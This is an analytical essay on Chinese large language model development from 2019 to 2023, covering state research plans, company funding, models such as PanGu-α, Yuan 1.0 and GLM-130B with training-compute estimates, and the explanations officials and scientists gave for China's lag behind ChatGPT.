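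Government demand probably affected which start-ups got rich more than whether anyone in China could have built a large language model. Vision was attractive for technical reasons even without demand from the police. Baidu's scaling curves, for example, had shown that extra data helped image classification far more than language. Engineers who train large vision networks also learn skills useful for language models, such as keeping many chips working together. Building a large language model also took few people. The GPT-3 paper has 31 authors, and China certainly still had that many capable language researchers.

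### Companies had their own money

Many observers think that companies set the direction of Chinese AI and the government mostly followed. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, observed that the technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the state set any targets. The national team fits this account, because the ministry approved businesses that Baidu and iFlytek already had. Baidu had opened its driverless car software to other companies in April 2017, seven months before its assignment, and iFlytek had been a speech company since 1999.

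Baidu reported spending about 19.5 billion yuan on research and development in 2020, about 35 times the megaproject's budget for that year's round. The comparison is rough because Baidu's figure covers everything from search to cars, but a company of that size did not need a 25-million-yuan grant to train a language model. The ministry also relied on outside money for at least half the cost of the applied tasks.

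The central government also funded related research outside the AI megaproject. *“云计算和大数据”重点专项2018年度项目申报指南* (2017) offered 625 million yuan for 20 tasks on cloud computing and big data in 2018, and one of its four areas included "human-like intelligence". Language researchers could therefore have received state money through other programmes, so a task's absence from the megaproject is weaker evidence of neglect than it first appears.

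Companies were free to take a different direction from the ministry. But for several years they pursued very large language models with far less determination than OpenAI, even though Baidu's own researchers had measured the gains from scale. Most large companies elsewhere were similarly cautious. The project guidelines can't be the main reason, because hesitation was also common among businesses that didn't depend on them. It seems more likely that officials and executives looked at the same products and customers and drew similar conclusions.

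The guidelines mattered more in universities, where researchers had no search advertising revenue to pay for a large training run. By October 2022, private money had started to fill this gap. The China Computer Federation, a professional society, and Zhipu AI, a Beijing company that builds language models, set up a fund to lower the barrier to research on large models. CCF (2022) offered successful applicants 100,000 to 200,000 yuan for a year, plus donated computing time. At 20 yuan per chip-hour, even the larger sum would buy less than 2 per cent of a GPT-3 training run. An academic could use the grant to study or adapt a model that someone else had already trained.

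## Chinese large models before ChatGPT

Baidu adapted pretraining to Chinese in 2019, and by July 2022 a team at Tsinghua University had trained a model with about as much compute as GPT-3. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) reviews 26 of the most significant Chinese models released between 2020 and 2022, including some that handle images or video. Nearly all 26 came out before the science ministry's foundation-model task of August 2022.

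### How the method reached China

Baidu published its first ERNIE model in April 2019, six months after BERT. BERT learns Chinese by guessing hidden characters one at a time, which can be too easy. If the middle character of 哈尔滨 (Harbin) is missing, a model can guess it from the characters on either side without learning anything about the city. Baidu's researchers hid whole names and phrases instead, so the model had to use the rest of the sentence. They reported better results than BERT on five Chinese tasks. ERNIE's full name includes the word "knowledge", which the 2017 plan also used, but the model still learned from raw text, and Baidu added knowledge through its choice of what to hide.

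Chinese researchers took longer to build large models than to adopt the method. Ding and Xiao list CPM, from December 2020, as China's first large-scale pretrained model. It had 2.6 billion parameters, about 1.5 per cent as many as GPT-3.

CPM came from Tsinghua and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit founded in November 2018. The science ministry, Beijing's city government and the city's Party committee sponsor the academy, which brings professors together with leaders of companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and ByteDance. In March 2021 the academy presented Wu Dao 1.0, a family of models that included CPM, GLM (an 11-billion-parameter language model) and a smaller model that matches pictures with text.

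Wu Dao 2.0 followed in June and was publicized as having 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. It was another family of separate models, though English-language reports described it as a single system that could do everything from writing text to protein folding. Ding and Xiao call it overhyped. No paper clearly describes the 1.75-trillion-parameter model, so outsiders can't properly assess what it could do.

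### Two Chinese counterparts to GPT-3

PanGu-α, from April 2021, is much better documented. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren et al., 2021) describes a 207-billion-parameter model that Huawei built with Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state laboratory in Shenzhen, and other partners. Like GPT-3, it is a dense model, meaning it uses essentially all its parameters for every token. The team started with nearly 80 terabytes of raw material and kept 1.1 terabytes of Chinese text, mostly web pages and e-books. They trained the model on 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend chips, then moved half of them to other experiments partway through.

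It is unclear how much text the largest version of PanGu-α was trained on. Ding and Xiao report that the team stopped after 40 billion tokens, but the step counts and batch sizes in the PanGu-α paper multiply to about 400 billion. The lower figure seems more likely, since researchers at the server maker Inspur used a similar figure and the PanGu-α team called its own models under-trained. If the lower figure is right, the model was trained with about a sixth of GPT-3's compute.

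The team published benchmark scores only for versions with 2.6 and 13 billion parameters. The larger of the two did better on most tasks but worse at judging whether one sentence follows from another. For the full model, the team reported a perplexity of 15.6 on held-out web text, against 19.3 for the smallest version, and published a set of sample outputs. The longer answers were plausible but included irrelevant, repetitive or illogical sentences.

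Inspur launched a dense model, Yuan 1.0, on 28 September 2021, according to AMiner's news bulletin *洞察 AI 前沿情报* (2021). The paper *Yuan 1.0* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the model had 245 billion parameters and was trained on 180 billion tokens with 2,128 graphics processors. The team assembled 5 terabytes of Chinese text, which they believed was the largest such collection, after discarding more than 99 per cent of the raw web data. Their filters also removed text that contained any of 9,759 "sensitive words".

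On a test of factual questions, Yuan gave exactly the right answer 31 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 and 5 per cent for PanGu-α. The comparison favours Yuan, because ERNIE 3.0 had only 10 billion parameters and the PanGu-α score is the one Huawei's team had published for its 13-billion version. Inspur also asked 83 people whether a person or the model had written various poems, stories, news articles and dialogues. They were right 49 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. This is good evidence that Yuan could write fluent Chinese, but little evidence that it could reason or get facts right.

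By the usual count of six operations per parameter for each token, Yuan used about 16 per cent less training compute than GPT-3. Inspur's researchers counted eight, because their software discarded some intermediate results to save memory and then recalculated them. This put their figure for Yuan above GPT-3's, and Ding and Xiao repeat it.

### Why parameter counts misled

Wu Dao 2.0's 1.75 trillion parameters belonged to a mixture of experts, the design that Google researchers had used for a very large language model in 2017. Such a model is called sparse, because it uses only a few of its experts for each token. The Wu Dao model had 480 experts. Suppose that it used two of them at a time and that nearly all its parameters were in the experts. Each token would then pass through

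$$1.75 \text{ trillion} \times \frac{2}{480} \approx 7.3 \text{ billion}$$

parameters, about a twenty-fourth of what GPT-3 uses. The number of experts in use is an assumption, since no published paper gives it, but any small number leads to the same conclusion.

Training compute is a better basis for comparison. For a dense model, the usual formula needs only the parameters and the tokens. Tsinghua's GLM-130B, from 2022, had 130 billion parameters and trained on 400 billion tokens:

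$$6 \times 130 \text{ billion} \times 400 \text{ billion} \approx 3.1 \times 10^{23} \text{ operations}$$

This is almost exactly GPT-3's figure. A check based on the hardware gives a similar answer. The team had 768 A100 chips for about two months and reported using 32.5 per cent of their top speed, which comes to about $4 \times 10^{23}$ operations if the chips never stopped. In practice they stopped often because of hardware failures. (Ding and Xiao's table has a figure about seven times too low, apparently because it counts 96 chips where the team had 96 servers with eight chips each.)

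For a sparse model, Alibaba's M6-10T is the clearest case. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *M6-10T*, trained 10 trillion parameters in about ten days on 512 of Nvidia's V100 chips. They do not give a token count, but the hardware sets an upper limit. A V100 can do at most 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and ten days are 864,000 seconds:

$$512 \times 125 \times 10^{12} \times 864{,}000 \approx 5.5 \times 10^{22} \text{ operations}$$

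So M6-10T had 57 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but was trained with less than a fifth of the compute. The actual share was probably below a tenth, because chips rarely reach half their top speed in training and the team used only 256 of them in the first stage.

The way Alibaba trained the model makes its parameter count even less informative. In the first stage, all 48 layers shared one set of parameters, which saved a lot of memory. The team then copied that set into every layer and let the copies develop separately. A step took 14 seconds in the first stage and about 180 in the second. The whole run took ten days and 15,000 steps, which implies that roughly three quarters of the steps came before the layers had their own parameters. Lin and colleagues described their work as a way to train huge models efficiently, and left open whether the extra size improved results on actual tasks.

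The table compares the main models. Ding and Xiao give two very different compute figures for Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, so its compute entry is a range.

| Model | Made public | Main developers | Parameters | Design | Compute compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | April 2021 | Huawei, Peng Cheng Laboratory | 207 billion | Dense | About a sixth (uncertain) |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | June 2021 | Beijing academy | 1.75 trillion | Sparse | Unknown |
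| Yuan 1.0 | September 2021 | Inspur | 245 billion | Dense | About five sixths |
| M6-10T | October 2021 | Alibaba | 10 trillion | Sparse | Under a fifth |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | December 2021 | Baidu, Peng Cheng Laboratory | 260 billion | Dense | Between about an eighth and equal |
| GLM-130B | August 2022 | Tsinghua, Zhipu AI | 130 billion | Dense | Equal |

Sparse models are a good idea, and DeepSeek-R1 later used the same kind of design, but their parameter counts should not have been compared with those of dense models. Even among dense models, one with more parameters was not necessarily better. GLM-130B, the smallest of the three dense models, was trained on about three tokens per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3 and less than one for Yuan. Researchers now use 20 as a rule of thumb.

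### GLM-130B

*GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) includes an unusually frank history of the project, which began in December 2021 at Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group. The team wanted a model in Chinese and English that anyone could download, but no organisation would both pay for such a big project and let them give away the result.

The team got a small number of chips for test runs in January 2022 and soon found that training a model with over 100 billion parameters was harder than they had expected and very different from training one with 10 billion. Hardware failed at random, software written for smaller jobs broke, and sudden jumps in the training error ruined runs. More than 30 trial runs at full scale failed. In March they were still short of computing power, so they adapted their code to several kinds of chip, including Huawei's Ascend and the processors of China's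 Sunway supercomputers. The Beijing company Zhipu AI offered 96 servers in late April, and training ran from 6 May to 3 July.

The team compared the result with the original GPT-3 of 2020:

- On the test of passages with the last word missing, GLM-130B scored 80.2 per cent without examples and GPT-3 scored 76.2.
- On multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, it scored 44.8 per cent against 43.9, where guessing would give about 25.
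- On 24 varied and difficult tasks, it scored 13.3 without examples against GPT-3's 4.4. With three examples the scores were 15.1 and 13.2, so GLM-130B gained much less from examples.

It also beat ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which had twice as many parameters, by 24 points on a group of seven Chinese tests.

China therefore had a model on GPT-3's level a little over two years after GPT-3. But by then the leading American companies had more capable models. Google's PaLM, announced in April 2022, was trained with about eight times as much compute as GPT-3. Given one example, PaLM scored 37.8 on the same 24 tasks and GLM-130B scored 14.9.

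Ding and Xiao concluded that the best Chinese models were not far behind the best Western ones. They based this partly on parameter counts, which are weak evidence, and partly on test results, which are better evidence. For instance, Baidu's English version of ERNIE 3.0 set a record on SuperGLUE, a well-known set of language tests. Their conclusion is fair for models adapted to a particular test, but it looks too generous for general-purpose models, given the gap between GLM-130B and PaLM.

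### Who paid and who decided

Companies made their own decisions about most of the big models. Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu and Inspur all sell computing equipment or cloud services, so a record-breaking model also advertised those products and services. Huawei's researchers stressed that PanGu-α ran on Chinese chips and software, which was still rare. Only three of the 26 models that Ding and Xiao reviewed were explicitly trained without Nvidia's processors.

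Government money came mostly through new laboratories. Ding and Xiao single out the Beijing academy, Peng Cheng Laboratory and Zhejiang Lab, which a provincial government, a university and Alibaba set up in September 2017. Chinese ministries and foundations had usually divided research money into separate grants. The laboratories pooled money, staff and machines, which Ding and Xiao think may suit large models better because a single training run is expensive. The government paid for much of this, but scientists at the laboratories had more freedom to choose what to train than applicants to the AI megaproject did.

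The science ministry's position on large models was inconsistent. The project guidelines it published in July 2021 included no task on training large language models. On 24 September, AMiner reports, two of its departments co-hosted a forum in Beijing on research in "the era of large AI models", where the academy showed Wu Dao again. Some officials evidently took large models seriously a year before the ministry funded them through the megaproject.

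Peng Cheng Laboratory has the most direct link to the 2017 agenda. Its director, the Peking University computer scientist Gao Wen, had co-written a survey of machine perception for AI 2.0 in January 2017. The survey's lead author, Tian Yonghong, is also listed last on the PanGu-α paper. Another co-author, Huang Tiejun, went on to head the Beijing academy. Gao and Huang had therefore written about AI 2.0 without foreseeing large language models, and later ran institutes that built some of China's first ones.

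The laboratory provided computing support for both PanGu-α and ERNIE 3.0 Titan. The 2017 plan had called for equipment for large-scale training, though mainly to support other kinds of AI. A large computing cluster that a city buys for camera and traffic systems can also train a language model. The AI 2.0 scientists' investment in computing therefore proved more useful for large models than their research tasks did.

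GLM-130B had a different mix of support: grants from China's National Natural Science Foundation, a text collection from the Beijing academy and servers from Zhipu. The servers provided about 1.1 million chip-hours, worth 22 million yuan at the illustrative price of 20 yuan per chip-hour. That is slightly less than the average budget of a megaproject task in 2021, so the state was already offering sums of this size for AI research when the team couldn't find a sponsor.

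### What was still missing in late 2022

A pretrained model needs further training to become a good assistant. In his later lecture slides, *大模型时代的认知智能* ("Cognitive intelligence in the age of large models"), Tang Jie, who led the GLM project, compares pretraining to reading books. He compares instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests and good answers, to getting an education. He compares training on human feedback, in which people rank the model's answers, to learning to fit into society.

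The last two steps matter a lot. OpenAI reported in March 2022 that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The method was public almost nine months before ChatGPT. It was also much cheaper than pretraining, although a company had to hire people to write and rank answers.

About 5 per cent of GLM-130B's training tokens came from 74 existing datasets, rewritten as instructions, for tasks such as classifying reviews or picking out names. This probably helped it on tests that gave it no examples. But the tasks were much narrower than the requests people make of a chatbot, and nobody had ranked the model's answers. Tang's roadmap dates his team's work on aligning the model with users' intentions to December 2022, the month after ChatGPT came out.

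There was also no popular product. In January 2023, Ding and Xiao found only four models or platforms that the public could use: Yuan 1.0, GLM-130B, the Beijing academy's Wu Dao platform and Baidu's Wenxin platform. To use Yuan or GLM-130B, people had to describe their background and intended use and wait for approval. Developers had some reason for caution, and those behind 12 of the 26 projects had discussed ethical or governance problems such as bias and fake news. But because of the restrictions, few ordinary people tried the models, and developers learned little about what the public would want from them.

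The investment was not sustained either. Alibaba planned to train its 27-billion-parameter model PLUG for 120 days and stopped after 35. Ding and Xiao list three dense language models from 2021 with over 200 billion parameters, but only one from 2022 with over 100 billion, GLM-130B. They attribute the slowdown in model size partly to the Chinchilla result. That result was a good reason to train smaller models for longer, but GLM-130B's training ended when the team's 60 days on the servers ran out, while its score on the 57-subject test was still rising.

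## How officials and scientists explained the gap after ChatGPT

China's science minister, Wang Zhigang, gave the best-known official explanation to reporters on 5 March 2023, about three months after ChatGPT came out, at the opening of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. He said ChatGPT drew on language processing, which researchers had studied for many years, and stood out because it combined big data, computing power and strong algorithms effectively. He compared this to engines, which everyone can make but at varying quality, and to football, where all players dribble and shoot but it is hard to be as good as Messi. He added that years of research in China had brought some results and that the country had "made a lot of plans in this area", as translated in CCTV+'s *China to expand AI application scenarios to serve social, economic development* (2023).

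Wang was vaguer about when China would catch up, and English reports differ on what he meant. *直面基础研究难点、用梅西解释ChatGPT……科技部部长王志刚回应热点* (2023), in the ministry's newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports his remark with the idiom 拭目以待, which means watching expectantly to see what happens. CCTV+ translated this as needing "some time". South China Morning Post's *China's 'two sessions' 2023* (2023) has "wait and see", which can sound like a policy of holding back. Another South China Morning Post article, *China is playing catch-up in a ChatGPT world, Chinese lawmaker says*, adds that he wanted to wait because large language models often produce inaccurate answers. The Chinese report does not include this reason. Wang was conceding that China was behind, and there is little sign that he wanted it to hold back.

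Wang's published remarks don't mention the 2017 plan. He listed research projects on AI technology, eight principles for governing AI, and demonstration sites such as smart docks. He apparently didn't mention that his ministry had called for foundation models before ChatGPT existed, which would have been a better defence. He had said even less about the technology at a press conference in late February. According to Chen's *For the Chinese government, ChatGPT may be an advance*, he called ChatGPT "very hot indeed" and turned to ethical regulation without giving details.

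The comparison with Messi implies that China was taking the same approach but executing it less well. That is a fair description of Tsinghua's GLM-130B, which matched GPT-3 but not the best American models of 2022. It is a poor description of Wang's own ministry, because until 2022 the AI megaproject took a different approach, with language tasks that were mostly about knowledge graphs and explainable text.

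Wang came closer to the real difficulty when he talked about basic research in general. He said that the path is often unclear, the methods are uncertain and the failure rate is high. Science and Technology Daily lists how to pose the right research questions among the ministry's concerns. Wang did not apply his remarks to AI, and he also said that basic research should have "top-level design", meaning coordinated planning from above.

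Other people offered more specific causes, but the gap involved three separate facts, and a cause of one may not explain the others. In May 2020 China had nothing close to GPT-3. In 2022 the best American models were ahead of the best Chinese ones. In November 2022 no Chinese company had a chatbot comparable to ChatGPT that anyone could try.

### Vision and money

Bao Yungang, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology, wrote on Weibo that the reasons for the gap included the need for visionary leaders, top teams and a lot of funding. Jiang reports in *China's ChatGPT quandary the result of a lack of vision* that Bao also credited OpenAI's change of structure in 2019, when the non-profit created a way for investors to earn up to 100 times what they put in. But Bao pointed out that Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had not built ChatGPT either.

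This is a good reply, because only one organisation could be first. Suppose that twelve organisations had the skill and money to build something like ChatGPT, that three of them were Chinese, and that all had an equal chance. The first would come from outside China 75 per cent of the time. The best two would both come from outside China more than half the time:

$$\frac{9}{12} \times \frac{8}{11} \approx 0.55$$

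These numbers are invented, but they show that OpenAI's success is weak evidence of a failing specific to China. GLM-130B's measured lag behind Google's PaLM is better evidence.

A general shortage of money can't explain that lag. At the illustrative prices used earlier, Baidu's 2020 research and development budget would have paid for more than a thousand GPT-3 training runs. An unusual structure like OpenAI's can't be essential to building a large language model either, since Google built PaLM without one.

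Vision is harder to test as an explanation, because people tend to credit it to whoever succeeded. Some Chinese researchers do seem to have had a long-term aim. *Super intelligence*, a set of slides by Tang Jie of Tsinghua University, who led the GLM project, presents large models for "cognition" as part of a five-year plan begun in 2019. The diagram includes GLM-130B and ChatGLM, which came out in 2022 and 2023, so Tang must have redrawn it later, and it is only moderate evidence of what the team intended in 2019. Even so, the team could not find a sponsor for an open model, and those who wanted to build very large models were mostly not those who could easily pay for them.

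Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, told the Chinese edition of Global Times in May 2023 that he would most like to ask OpenAI's founding team why it had kept going after the market responded poorly to GPT-1 and GPT-2. Even a company with plenty of money and clever researchers can drop a project that has no customers after two attempts.

### Basic research and the habit of following

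Liang Zheng, who studies technology policy at Tsinghua, blamed companies for avoiding fundamental research. Jiang quotes him telling a Chinese newspaper, "No one is doing the step from 0 to 1." That was an overstatement, because Baidu had done basic research in 2017 when it measured scaling laws, although its team worked in California.

It is also doubtful that ChatGPT was a step from 0 to 1, since the papers on the transformer, pretraining and training on human feedback were already public. A lack of basic research may explain why the original ideas came from elsewhere, but not why Chinese companies were slow to combine them.

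Sun Maosong, of Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made a different argument for basic science. He thought that ChatGPT had widened the gap and that six months of Chinese effort had narrowed it somewhat, but without a qualitative change. He argued that breakthroughs in basic science would decide what came next because nobody yet understood how ChatGPT worked. According to Jin (2023), in *Basic Scientific Breakthroughs Are Key to LLM Development, AI Expert Says*, Sun noted that even Sam Altman admitted this. But if OpenAI built ChatGPT without understanding it, a lack of understanding does not explain why China was behind. Sun may still be right that the next generation of AI will depend on basic science.

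A blog post from December 2022, *What is hindering domestic teams from researching products like ChatGPT?*, blames the habits of companies that have spent years catching up. One is what its author calls "architectural superstition", in which managers accept a paper from Google or Microsoft without question but ignore the same theory when it comes from an expert in their own company. Someone who proposes a new design has to say which customer can use it, how much money it will make, and why nobody else has thought of it. The post also argues that American companies sell to a larger market, so they can spread the cost of development, pay higher salaries and support research that earns nothing for years.

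Baidu fits this description closely, because it did little with its own scaling results. But a habit of copying should have made China a fast follower, and while it was fairly fast to follow BERT, it was much slower to adopt training models with human feedback.

One way to reconcile these facts is that companies were following proven products more than promising papers. Until ChatGPT had users, it was unclear who wanted a general-purpose chatbot. In June 2023 Zhang Yaqin, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, said on a World Economic Forum panel that nearly a hundred generative AI companies had sprung up in China in about six months, according to the institute's account. The blog post had predicted a rush of this kind. This explanation probably accounts for the missing chatbot better than the others do, though it also applies to many companies outside China. Google had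 also held back, and Jiang describes how it hurried out a preview of its chatbot Bard after ChatGPT's success.

### Censorship and the crackdown on technology companies

Li Yuan, a columnist for The New York Times, put much more of the blame on the government. Her column *Why China Didn't Invent ChatGPT* (17 February 2023) argues that tighter censorship and heavier state control had held the industry back, along with entrepreneurs' reluctance to invest for the long term. Xu Chenggang, an economist at Stanford, told her that no major technology product can be separated from the system in which people develop it.

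Censorship could have contributed to the gap by leaving models too little text to learn from, or by making companies afraid of what a chatbot might say. The evidence for a shortage of text is weak. Inspur filtered out texts with sensitive words, and its model still wrote fluent Chinese. GLM-130B could also learn from English text.

A more plausible explanation is that companies feared what a model might say. Yuan records an industry joke that machines must learn both how to speak and how not to speak. Baidu had shown with its image generator, ERNIE-ViLG, that a company could release such a tool and block sensitive requests. It would not produce images of Tiananmen Square, though users reportedly found it better than OpenAI's DALL-E at Chinese cultural imagery (Fortune, 2023). Blocking is harder in a conversation, where a user can approach a forbidden subject in many ways. This gave companies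 a reason to make people apply for access, although OpenAI had also made developers apply to use GPT-3 until late 2021.

Censorship may well have delayed a public chatbot, and so delayed what developers could learn from millions of users. It can't have made one impossible, because Chinese companies released chatbots in 2023 while the censorship remained. It also does little to explain the lag in the underlying models, which a laboratory can train and test without releasing them.

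The crackdown on technology companies began in November 2020, when regulators stopped Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, from going public, and it lasted into 2022. Yuan describes officials punishing leading entrepreneurs and companies, and the state taking small stakes and board seats in some firms. The language-learning app Duolingo disappeared from Chinese app stores for almost a year. She argues that companies and investors already preferred quick profits, and that the crackdown made a long and expensive research project even less appealing.

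The timing only partly supports this explanation. OpenAI announced GPT-3 six months before the crackdown started, when China's largest language models were far smaller, so the crackdown can't explain the original gap. Several of China's largest models also came out after it began, in 2021, including one from Alibaba, which was among the main targets.

The slowdown of 2022 fits the crackdown explanation better, since a frightened company might finish its existing projects and not start new ones. But the Chinchilla result, which favoured smaller models, came out that spring and would have had a similar effect on model size. Separating the two effects would require figures on what each company spent on language models before and after November 2020, which companies don't publish. The crackdown is a reasonable partial explanation for 2021 and 2022, but it's unclear how large a part it played.

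Xu's warning was mainly about the future. He doubted that Chinese companies could keep producing innovations like Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, once the open environment was gone. The later success of DeepSeek-R1 is evidence against a strong version of that forecast.

### Chips and engineering

Access to chips explains very little of the gap that ChatGPT revealed, though many people cited it. The United States did not restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China until October 2022. By then, OpenAI had finished training the model behind ChatGPT, and Chinese teams had built all the large models discussed above, most of them with Nvidia processors. Huawei is a partial exception, because earlier American rules had cut it off from the Taiwanese manufacturer of its Ascend chips in September 2020. The GLM team's chip shortage in early 2022 also came before the October 2022 controls.

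The chip shortage matters much more for the period after ChatGPT's release than for the years before it. A year after the release, Che Pan's *OpenAI's ChatGPT took the AI world by storm a year ago* described a market of more than 100 Chinese large language models that lacked access to advanced chips. People facing this shortage in late 2023 could easily assume that it had also held China back in earlier years.

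Liu Qingfeng, the founder of the speech company iFlytek and a member of the National People's Congress, thought the problem was a lack of skill. In March 2023 he said Chinese institutions had released a number of large language models but still had to work out general-purpose pretraining and learning from human feedback. He asked for state-level special projects to bring together companies, universities and the new national laboratories, and for a national platform to collect high-quality data, according to the South China Morning Post. Zhou Hongyi submitted a similar proposal to China's top political advisory body, calling for pairs of large companies and research institutes modelled on Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Global Times' *China has done a lot of planning, research in AI chatbots* (2023). Both men ran companies that stood to gain from such projects, though their diagnosis could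 still be right.

Other engineers and scientists agreed with much of it. Zheng Weimin, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, told a conference in Guiyang in May 2023 that the advances around ChatGPT lay in cleaning data, in feedback from human annotators and in engineering the whole system. He said that a better way of dividing a large model's work between processors on one of China's Sunway supercomputers had raised performance by up to 1.6 times, as Xie and Zhang (2023) reported in the Guiyang Daily. A gain of that size would cut the cost of a 14-million-yuan training run to less than 9 million. Zhou had also commented on human feedback. He believed that OpenAI had needed only about 100,000 questions to get from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, while many companies had used several million with worse results.

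In April 2023, Zhang Zhihua, a machine learning researcher at Peking University, wrote in *关于我国人工智能发展现状的分析和建议* that China's main problem was a shortage of top people who had mastered both algorithms and engineering. He said Chinese researchers were strong in computer vision and deep learning but relatively weak in language processing and reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used to train its models from human rankings. He thought vision had done well partly because images are not tied to any one country, so Chinese researchers could follow international work closely, and partly because it had a clear market.

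The under-trained models and failed runs of 2021 and 2022 support the engineering explanation, but skill of this kind comes mostly from practice. *GLM* dates ChatGLM, the chatbot from Tang's team, to March 2023, only a few months after the team began aligning a model with users' intentions. Tang still saw a "generational gap" between Chinese and American work, so the lack of skill was real. But it started to shrink within months of serious effort, so it looks like a result of earlier choices about what to attempt as well as a cause of the delay.

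Not everyone thought there was much to explain. One expert in a collection of views on Tsinghua University's website called ChatGPT a product with "very limited application" and warned investors against pouring money into it.

### What the AI 2.0 scientists said

Pan Yunhe now describes AI 2.0 in a way that fits large models much better than his 2016 paper did. In a speech in Ningbo in September 2024, he said that the first 50 years of AI had focused on reasoning and action, and that AI 2.0 was about recognition and generation. He called AI-generated content a major breakthrough and said that large models had become the core technology of big-data intelligence and cross-media intelligence, according to China News Service.

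This is a large concession, because two of his five directions now depend on a method he had not proposed. But Pan presented it as AI 2.0 continuing to develop, and the report includes no acknowledgement that he had expected something else. A scientist is entitled to update a concept, but nobody can check whether AI 2.0 was a good forecast if it can come to mean whatever succeeds.

Pan has also kept his preference for building up from particular fields. In September 2025, according to GMT8 Press, he suggested that developers might more naturally train specialised large models first and then combine them into general ones, since people become specialists before they become generalists. GPT developed in the opposite order, from broad pretraining to particular tasks. Most education also teaches general skills such as reading and writing before specialised ones such as surgery.

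Wu Fei, Pan's colleague at Zhejiang University and a co-author of the 2020 account of the plan, wrote about ChatGPT within months of its release. In *Toward a More General Empowering Artificial Intelligence*, Lyu and Wu (2023) say that large language models have shown more general intelligence than earlier AI but still rely heavily on statistical patterns. They cite Pan's 2016 paper when they introduce the pursuit of general AI, but don't mention its 60-year forecast or discuss why the AI 2.0 agenda had taken a different approach.

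Gao Wen responded to ChatGPT mostly by building large models. Newsgd's *What's the future of AI in the GBA?* (2023) reports that he said in May 2023 that his team at Peng Cheng Laboratory was training a model similar to ChatGPT. The abstract of his 2024 talk, published by Hong Kong Polytechnic University, attributes the breakthroughs of large models to computing power and announces a base model with 200 billion parameters. This emphasis on computing power is close to the view of AI that the 2017 agenda lacked. Gao had less to retract than Pan, because he had written about machine perception for AI 2.0 and his laboratory had helped with large models since 2021.

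Zheng Nanning, who had argued in 2017 that machines could never completely replace people, gave a new history of the field in four stages in July 2025. Song and Chen (2025), in *WAIC2025：AI加速重构产业生态*, list the stages as expert systems, features that people pick by hand, deep learning from raw data and labels, and a future stage in which machines pursue goals that people set and achieve general intelligence. Zheng placed current AI in the third stage. Song and Chen do not mention where he placed the hybrid intelligence of 2017 or whether he had changed his mind about replacement.

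Neither these statements nor Wang's include an admission of a forecasting error. His vice minister Wu Zhaohui said in a 2023 speech that ChatGPT would bring a new industrial revolution, but also defended human-machine collaboration, according to CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development* (2023). Zhang Bo, a senior AI scientist at Tsinghua, gave the frankest assessment. The Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao reported that he told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2023 that earlier AI, whether it relied on knowledge or on data, could do only single tasks in limited fields, and that ChatGPT's ability to handle many tasks in any field was a major breakthrough. He was in effect saying that the older approaches had not led to generality, but he did not connect this with the plan.

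The critics hardly mentioned the plan either, and instead blamed companies, investors, censors, training and chips. Caution may be one reason, since Chinese scientists take a risk when they criticise a strategy the State Council approved. But the critics may also have been right about where most of the responsibility lay, because companies had the money and chose their own projects. Liu and Zhou wanted more state projects, so they evidently thought the government could pick the right target now that everyone could see it. Yuan, by contrast, treated central direction itself as the problem, although state-backed laboratories in Beijing and Shenzhen had helped build several of China's first large models.

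Zhang Zhihua came closest to connecting the two kinds of blame when he complained that project targets drove the work of PhD students. The AI megaproject's detailed targets probably had this effect, since a student whose supervisor had promised a certain accuracy had little freedom to test what a much larger network could do.

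## The turn to large models from 2023 to 2026

While officials and scientists were still explaining why China had no ChatGPT, Chinese companies were releasing chatbots. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to invited users on 16 March 2023. Alibaba and SenseTime presented theirs in April, and iFlytek followed in early May. The science ministry had put SenseTime and iFlytek on its "national team" for vision and speech. Even these companies, which had benefited from the earlier agenda, changed direction within about six months of ChatGPT's release.

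### From a sentence in April to a five-year plan

The Politburo, the Communist Party's 24-member leadership body, devoted one sentence to AI at a meeting about the economy on 28 April 2023. In China Daily's *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023), the sentence begins, "Importance must be attached to the development of artificial general intelligence." The Politburo also called for a good environment for innovation and attention to risks. The sentence doesn't mention large models, but the Chinese term for "artificial general intelligence", also used in the 2017 plan, can mean "general-purpose AI", which would fairly describe ChatGPT.

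According to Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, this was the first time the published account of a Politburo meeting had promoted general AI. Beijing city officials evidently took general AI to include large models, because their measures of 23 May, less than four weeks later, addressed the needs of companies training them. The officials called the need for computing power "urgent" and planned a "compute partnership" between Alibaba's cloud business and a local supercomputing centre. The partners would pool and subsidise computing power, apparently with priority for large-model teams in the city. Nine organisations joined a similar partnership for data. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson 2025) reports that the measures also covered open datasets for pretraining and operating systems for large models.

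Meanwhile, the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, was writing rules for generative AI. Its April draft would have made companies guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, which nobody could do for billions of web pages. The Carnegie Endowment recounts that Chinese scholars published proposals for softer wording, and that Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final version, which took effect on 15 August 2023, only required companies to take effective steps to improve those qualities. The regulator also exempted anyone who did not offer a service to the public in China, so a laboratory could train a model of any size without waiting for approval. The rules apply to any model that generates text, images, audio or video, and don't single out large ones. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August, nine months after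 ChatGPT came out.

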